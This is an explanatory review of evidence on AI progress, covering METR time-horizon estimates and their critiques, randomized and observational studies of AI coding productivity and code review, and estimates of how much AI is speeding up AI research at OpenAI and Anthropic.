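By late 2026, many of the original tasks had become too easy for leading models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on newer, harder tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now finish checkable tasks that take a person several working days. In March 2025, the longest horizon, measured by how long a task takes a person, was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

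Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive, since timing three people on 40 tasks of 30 hours each would take 3,600 hours of skilled work.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. On the design task, models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". With so few judgement tasks, it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them.

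One likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A program can check code or a calculation within seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Real work mixes tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are hard to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates far shorter horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal task records.

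### Which parts of the time horizon hold up?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 models on the 228 tasks in METR's suite. METR (2026) had expanded the suite from 170 tasks in January, raising the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

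Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models too, but difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The researchers repeatedly set aside groups of related tasks and predicted the models' results on them. Their method was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

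The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their estimates moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates. The general upward trend also remains, but the relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay the same beyond the roughly 30 hours that the tasks now cover.

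The re-analysis assumes that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound. According to the re-analysis, human time is also not always a good guide to difficulty. METR found only a weak link between human time and model success in video understanding, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of paid work. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore not apply to other jobs.

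A second check, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. Some of these times are estimates or come from only a few people, and the averages leave out failed attempts. Accounting for the failures makes the tasks effectively longer and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

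Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress. The error matters much more for estimating what a model can do today than for estimating how fast models are improving.

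METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Their times would then make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, so the newest models' estimated horizons would be too low and the real trend would be steeper.

Accurate measurements of past progress aren't enough to predict future progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. All four fit the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

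### Equal gains need not have equal effects

The time horizon is appealing partly because it has a unit, which most benchmark scores lack. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts benchmark scores with temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, but there is no reason to think that each extra benchmark point is the same amount of ability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but not "50% better".

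More elaborate scales have the same problem. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a number that predicts who will win the next game. This works well in chess because being good at the game is almost the same as winning it. But a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding comparisons isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding. Epoch AI's combined index uses a formula to convert scores into ability, counting a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Researchers chose that formula, and a different one could fit the scores equally well.

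Lewis argues that measuring in hours does not solve this either, because task length is not the same as ability. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. If each doubling counted equally instead, going from one minute to two would be as large an advance as going from 12 hours to 24. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is direct evidence that multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard.

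The value of an improvement also depends on what the model is used for. An autopilot may be useless until it is right almost every time, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. In a search for scientific breakthroughs, a model that succeeds 1% of the time could be worth much more than one that never does. The delegation threshold from the report-writing example has the same effect on a small scale. With a threshold of 25%, an improvement from 10% to 20% saves the writer no time, but an improvement from 20% to 30% makes the model worth using.

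Evaluators can estimate operational effect without finding the true scale of ability, because a loop already has natural units, such as days per release or dollars per repaired flaw. Benchmark points don't convert to these units at a fixed rate, so an evaluator has to measure the conversion separately for each use.

### When a score is too low

Some of the gap between test results and usable work comes from weak elicitation, meaning the testers did not get the model's best performance. In the merge study, METR used results from a single scaffold, and it expects better prompting would fix many of the problems with code quality and project conventions. A company that uses a model every day has good reason to write better prompts once and reuse them, so it may see higher acceptance rates than the study did, even with the same model.

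Scores from single attempts can also be too low, because users can retry. But Nguyen and Fithian found that attempts at the same task are far from independent. Under METR's original assumptions, a model's repeated runs on a task should all have succeeded or all have failed about 60% of the time. They did so 83% of the time. At its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, a model therefore tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, but users can learn which tasks to hand over, and on those the model is much more dependable than it is on average.

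Broken tasks limit the score a model can reach. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, a model that completes 90% of the remaining tasks scores 81%, and one that completes 99% of them scores 89.1%. The second model scores only about eight points higher, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes on the tasks that can be passed, which could greatly reduce the checking it needs.

Measuring models at a fixed success rate may also hide progress. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so a 50% standard can require a model to succeed more often than a skilled person would. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes comparing models with people instead, and argues that METR's trends probably understate how quickly software models are approaching human level. Its headline figure of over 800,000 years is absurd, which illustrates the weakness of the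 approach, and the author agrees that the estimates are quite sensitive to how well the human testers performed.

Saturation, where models complete nearly everything in a test, hides further improvement. It also makes the time horizon unstable, because few tasks remain that a leading model might fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was so high because the suite had too few hard tasks to rule out a much more capable model. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

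## Do strong coding scores mean that software is delivered sooner?

In the most recent studies of real work, programmers with AI write far more code and merge more changes. The number of releases rises much less, and there is little evidence that individual changes reach users sooner.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the result is no longer a guide to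 current tools.

Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. The coin flip made the two groups of tasks similar on average. Because developers defined the tasks beforehand, producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces couldn't make AI look more productive. The researchers compared the working time developers reported for the two groups, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

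Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, but they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Screen recordings showed where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the model's output and doing nothing visible. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

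- The developers were too optimistic about how useful AI would be.
- They knew their own code so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The models were unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of their output.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The evidence was unclear for ten explanations, such as developers accepting a slower pace because AI made the work easier, and it pointed against the other six. The trial had too few developers to separate these causes reliably. One participant suggests another cause in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. While a prompt was running, this developer would often open social media and stay there long after the model had finished, though this happened less during the trial.

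A benchmark score could not have predicted the slowdown, because benchmarks don't compare the model with someone who has known the code for five years. The trial also measured hours of work rather than delivery time, so it left out the days that a finished change might wait for a reviewer or a release.

### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Its February report (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

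METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

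| Problem in the second trial | Likely effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| Enthusiastic AI users refused to take part | Too small |
| Participants held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up | Too small |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse | Too small |
| Some developers didn't finish tasks that they had to do without AI | Too small, if they gave up on the longest ones |
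| Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't tell how long each task took | Too small if they counted time spent on other work, too large if they left out time spent supervising |
| Some did a task to a different standard with AI, such as writing more tests | Too small if the extra work took time, too large if they cut corners |

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of that increase.

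A re-analysis gives a rough idea of how much the selection of tasks could matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Tasks that never entered the trial probably resembled those with the larger gains, but the data can't show how much AI would have sped them up.

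### Faster work and more valuable work

Another approach is to ask people how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

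These answers can both be right, because people change what they work on. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis, and AI cuts this to 30. The researcher uses the ten free hours to build two interactive dashboards, which would have taken 40 hours each without AI but together are only as valuable as 20 hours of the old analysis. The analysis now goes 1.33 times as fast. The whole week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to work three times as fast, but that output is only 1.5 times as valuable as a week's work used to be.

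In a May note on this effect, METR (2026) gives the general rule, where uplift means how much better people do with AI than without it:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The uplift on old tasks understates AI's benefit because it leaves out the gain from switching to work that AI has made quicker, while the uplift on new tasks overstates it by counting the full time that manual work would have taken, even for things that nobody would have done by hand. METR's trials measured something in between, since developers chose their tasks knowing that they might or might not have AI.

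There are good reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Participants in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

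### From written code to merged changes

Companies' records don't depend on people's memories, and they cover far more programmers than METR's trials do. But they usually count pieces of work, which can vary in size and value.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines the largest early experiments, three trials run in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random group early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

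"Tasks" here means pull requests per week, and Copilot then used a version of GPT-3.5 (InfoQ, 2024). According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, and less experienced developers gained more. That difference in gains is compatible with the slowdown in METR's trial, where the developers were experts on their own projects.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several generations of AI coding tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for others to use. Interactive agents write and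 edit code while the programmer works alongside them.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

These figures average each developer's own percentage change, so developers who used to write little code can raise them a lot. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

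Developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI tools, and they may have adopted them just as they began a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Commits didn't rise lastingly after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, but rose by 23% after they started using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the increase in commits after developers adopted AI tools.

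The gains shrink with each step towards a release, which fits the idea of weak links, since people still do much of the reviewing and testing. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, so extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. This figure is rough because their model of production is highly simplified. But the larger gains from agents at the pull request stage suggest that AI is starting to take over some of the later steps.

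*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found a smaller increase in merged pull requests at Microsoft. Engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than the researchers predicted from the records of colleagues who used neither tool (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Microsoft's engineers already had older AI coding tools, so this is the gain from adding agents, not the total effect of AI.

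An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month, but the gain at Microsoft did not clearly decline. The Microsoft study's authors work for the company, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they did not measure code quality.

### Review takes longer or becomes lighter

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on review. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to each merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from before and after the announcement. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

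AI may not have caused all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Other statistical methods gave smaller estimates, one of them not statistically significant. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable to AI, because developers had unlimited access to the tools and many projects were new. In projects that began in 2022 or later, pull requests rose by 44% after a developer adopted AI. In older projects, the rise was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's result for mature projects.

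Developers didn't seem to be splitting their work to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%.

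AI-written changes also moved through review more slowly. He et al. compared them with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to be ready and merged. Their time from first commit to opening a pull request was only about 3% shorter, but this measure leaves out any earlier work, so it doesn't show how much writing time AI saved in total.

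Delays across the company match what the queue arithmetic predicts when more work reaches the same reviewers. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold then fell, mainly because more changes skipped careful human review. Among changes that received a written human comment, the threshold was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

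Other evidence on review times is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, but by a negligible margin. This may be because developers give agents the tasks that suit them best.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over time in a survey, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which participants reported no time saving on average. One participant said that AI had increased the time spent asking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

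### Has lighter review led to more defects?

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a pull request for a bug fix in the same project than one for a new feature.

However, the researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times with AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether programmers were finally clearing old bugs, which would be a benefit of AI, or fixing new ones, which would be a drawback. The study also has no data on outages or bugs that customers found, and code that becomes harder to maintain could take years to cause problems.

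The company still merged about 85% of its pull requests, down from 91%. In METR's merge study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Engineers at the company could correct the model's work before submitting it, which may explain part of the difference. Lighter review could also have let weaker changes through, and a merge rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

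### Do users get the software sooner?

A 20% increase in releases suggests that some of the extra code reaches users, but the increase is uneven. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of two other agents. The estimate covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, so it leaves out people who released their first program with AI's help.

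The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the app stores studied. The share of new iPhone and iPad apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

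The new apps may be worse, or there may be too many for users to discover. Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of value. A small program that saves a single company hours of work each week would look like a failure in these figures. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may include some of the most useful results.

None of these studies timed a change from request to use. METR's trials measured hours of work, and He and colleagues stopped timing when a change was merged into the project. Demirer and colleagues counted releases but not how long each feature took to reach one. The studies leave out the time a team spends deciding what to build and the wait between merging a change and releasing it. AI could have shortened either without affecting the figures reported here.

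### Do better models bring larger gains?

If higher coding scores lead to faster delivery, each new model should increase the gains. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of this among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Its effect on their commits was fairly stable under two successive models, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The researchers conclude that better models explain more of the increase than developers' practice with the tool does.

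He and colleagues did not find the same pattern. At their company, AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, but developers' output rose with their accumulated use of AI. The test is weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and non-users may also have benefited from better AI reviewers. The two studies also measured different steps, so a better model could have produced many more commits without a matching rise in pull requests.

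The choice of tool matters too. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without it, compared with 11% more for Claude Code. This differs from public comparisons in early 2026, which generally rated Claude Code higher for autonomous work. The engineers chose their own tools, so they may have used them for different kinds of work. Copilot CLI may also fit Microsoft's systems better, an advantage that wouldn't carry over to another company.

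## Is AI speeding up the development of AI?

AI is very likely speeding up its own development, but researchers disagree about how much. The leading outside estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Most of the evidence about AI's part in that change isn't public.

AI researchers think of a way to improve models, write code to test it, run experiments, interpret the results and build what works into the next model. That model then helps with the next round of this work, so a gain in one round can speed up later ones. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, especially when it needs little human help.

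AI development produces models, and developers judge models largely by benchmark scores. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI has sped up this development therefore ends up using those scores, with all their faults, to measure the real-world effect itself.

### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI, which published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a follow-up with the same title that November. The follow-up sorts the measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include spending on AI agents and researchers' time. Process covers research activity and researchers' opinions of the tools. Outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

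Researchers' use of AI agents has grown quickly. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using $23,000 a day by November. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. This ratio counts all running time, whether or not the agent produces anything useful.

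OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August their use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their use, and people continued to set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

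The growth in technical help from agents may matter more than it seems to, because a researcher who gets an immediate answer from an agent doesn't have to wait for a colleague. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that received those requests instead.

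OpenAI also measured how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In November it reported that agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

For its September analysis, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the success rates depend on that agent's judgement and may not apply to the excluded tasks. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, but the agents could still save a lot of time. If a researcher spends 20 minutes steering an agent through a task that would have taken them six hours, and another 40 minutes checking the result, the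 agent has saved them five hours.

### Why more experiments need not mean more discoveries

OpenAI counts code and experiments as outputs, but they are intermediate steps in the whole loop, whose output is better models.

Lines of code are the weaker of the two measures. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. An agent may write longer code for the same purpose, or code for a minor tool that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

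Experiment counts measure AI development more directly. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose along with the use of agents, and in August 2026 it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a good deal over this period, which alone would have let researchers run more experiments.

The extra experiments may also be less likely to succeed than the old ones. Suppose a team can run 20 experiments a month, so it tests its 20 best ideas, and 10% of them work. That gives two improvements a month. Agents then let the team run 60 experiments a month, but only 2% of the 40 additional ideas work, which adds 0.8 improvements. The team runs three times as many experiments but makes only 40% more improvements.

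If 5% of the useless ideas look good by chance, those 40 extra experiments also produce about two false leads, which take more time and computing power to rule out.

The number of experiments can understate the gain, though. If a fifth of a team's experiments used to produce nothing because of bugs, and agents now catch those bugs beforehand, the team gets 25% more results from the same number of runs. An agent that stops a bad training run early also frees computing power for other work, which may not show up as an extra experiment.

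OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these figures do. As agents take over more tasks, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks hardest to automate, and computing power may become a tighter limit.

### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure of how far AI has taken over research, which is the share of the work AI performs. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it may include errors that models make when judging their own work.

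Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the speedup from Claude's 26% share. If that share took no human time, and people did the other 74% exactly as before, they would get through the work 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower if Claude's share used to take much less than 26% of the time or if supervising Claude takes a lot of time.

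The company also has internal test results, reported by Tom's Hardware. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In another test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

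Real training has not become 52 times cheaper as a result. Code that engineers have already tuned probably has less waste left than the code in a test.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside evaluator, studied the whole process of AI development at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Its staff there, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

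METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR calls this estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence comes from scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The later trend rises 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

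Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added unreleased models. The added models make it harder to believe that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, which one could argue from the released models alone.

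When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would favour the smaller estimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The result also depends on the formula the index uses to turn scores into ability. The index consists of tasks with clear answers, so showing an equal acceleration in research judgement or other loosely defined work would require separate evidence.

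Some of that evidence may exist, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still say that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

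The missing parts include METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, and its analysis of what might slow research down in future. Readers can therefore roughly check the 1.9 figure, but not the explanation for it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

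### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. At that share, if Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves, doesn't explain the change. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR, in its 80% figure, credits AI with progress that came from computing power for experiments.

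The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress means better methods for building models. Labour is the combined research work of people and AI. Labour and computing power multiply because each is of little use without the other. Researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and they need ideas worth testing to make use of it.

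The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress. If compute stays fixed, doubling the rate takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. The table gives the labour needed when compute rises as well. Each increase is relative to the earlier trend, which already included normal growth in staff and computers. Labour's share of the gain is measured on a logarithmic scale, so that the shares of labour and compute, which are multiplied together, add up to 100%.

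| Research compute | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.5× | 100% |
| 1.5× | 2.5× | 74% |
| 2× | 2× | 55% |
| 3× | 1.4× | 29% |

Tadepalli expects Anthropic to be near the third row. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas ready to test, so the company benefits from doubling its research compute too. Labour then gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that proportion gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes. AI's part of the extra 0.9 years falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

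The split depends on how easily Anthropic can get more computing power. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists this as the main weakness. The simple version assumes that an extra unit of compute always costs the same, but in practice Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If each unit becomes more expensive as research uses more, the company will add less compute, and AI's share of the credit will rise.

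Tadepalli responds that for AI to account for 80% of the combined gain from labour and compute, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling. Alternatively, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the worthwhile increase in compute after a full year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe of a leading AI company.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that companies can move computing power around quickly. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by a further 59.2%, and OpenAI gave about 85% of the freed amount to other models. But OpenAI was moving computing power between similar jobs on machines it already had, which is an easier decision than taking machines away from customers.

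Published figures don't show how much research compute has grown. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes spending on training and on serving customers. If research compute was already growing fourfold a year before October 2025, continued growth at that rate would help maintain the old pace but wouldn't explain why the pace doubled.

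The two sides may also mean different things by "due to AI". Suppose Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made experiments so easy to set up. Without AI, it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so the whole gain would be due to AI. But if a law capped research compute, the 36% would disappear even though the models were just as capable. Tadepalli has this second case in mind and concludes that the evidence favours regulating research compute. A forecaster who expects chips to stay scarce should also use the smaller share.

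### What a doubling would imply for researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

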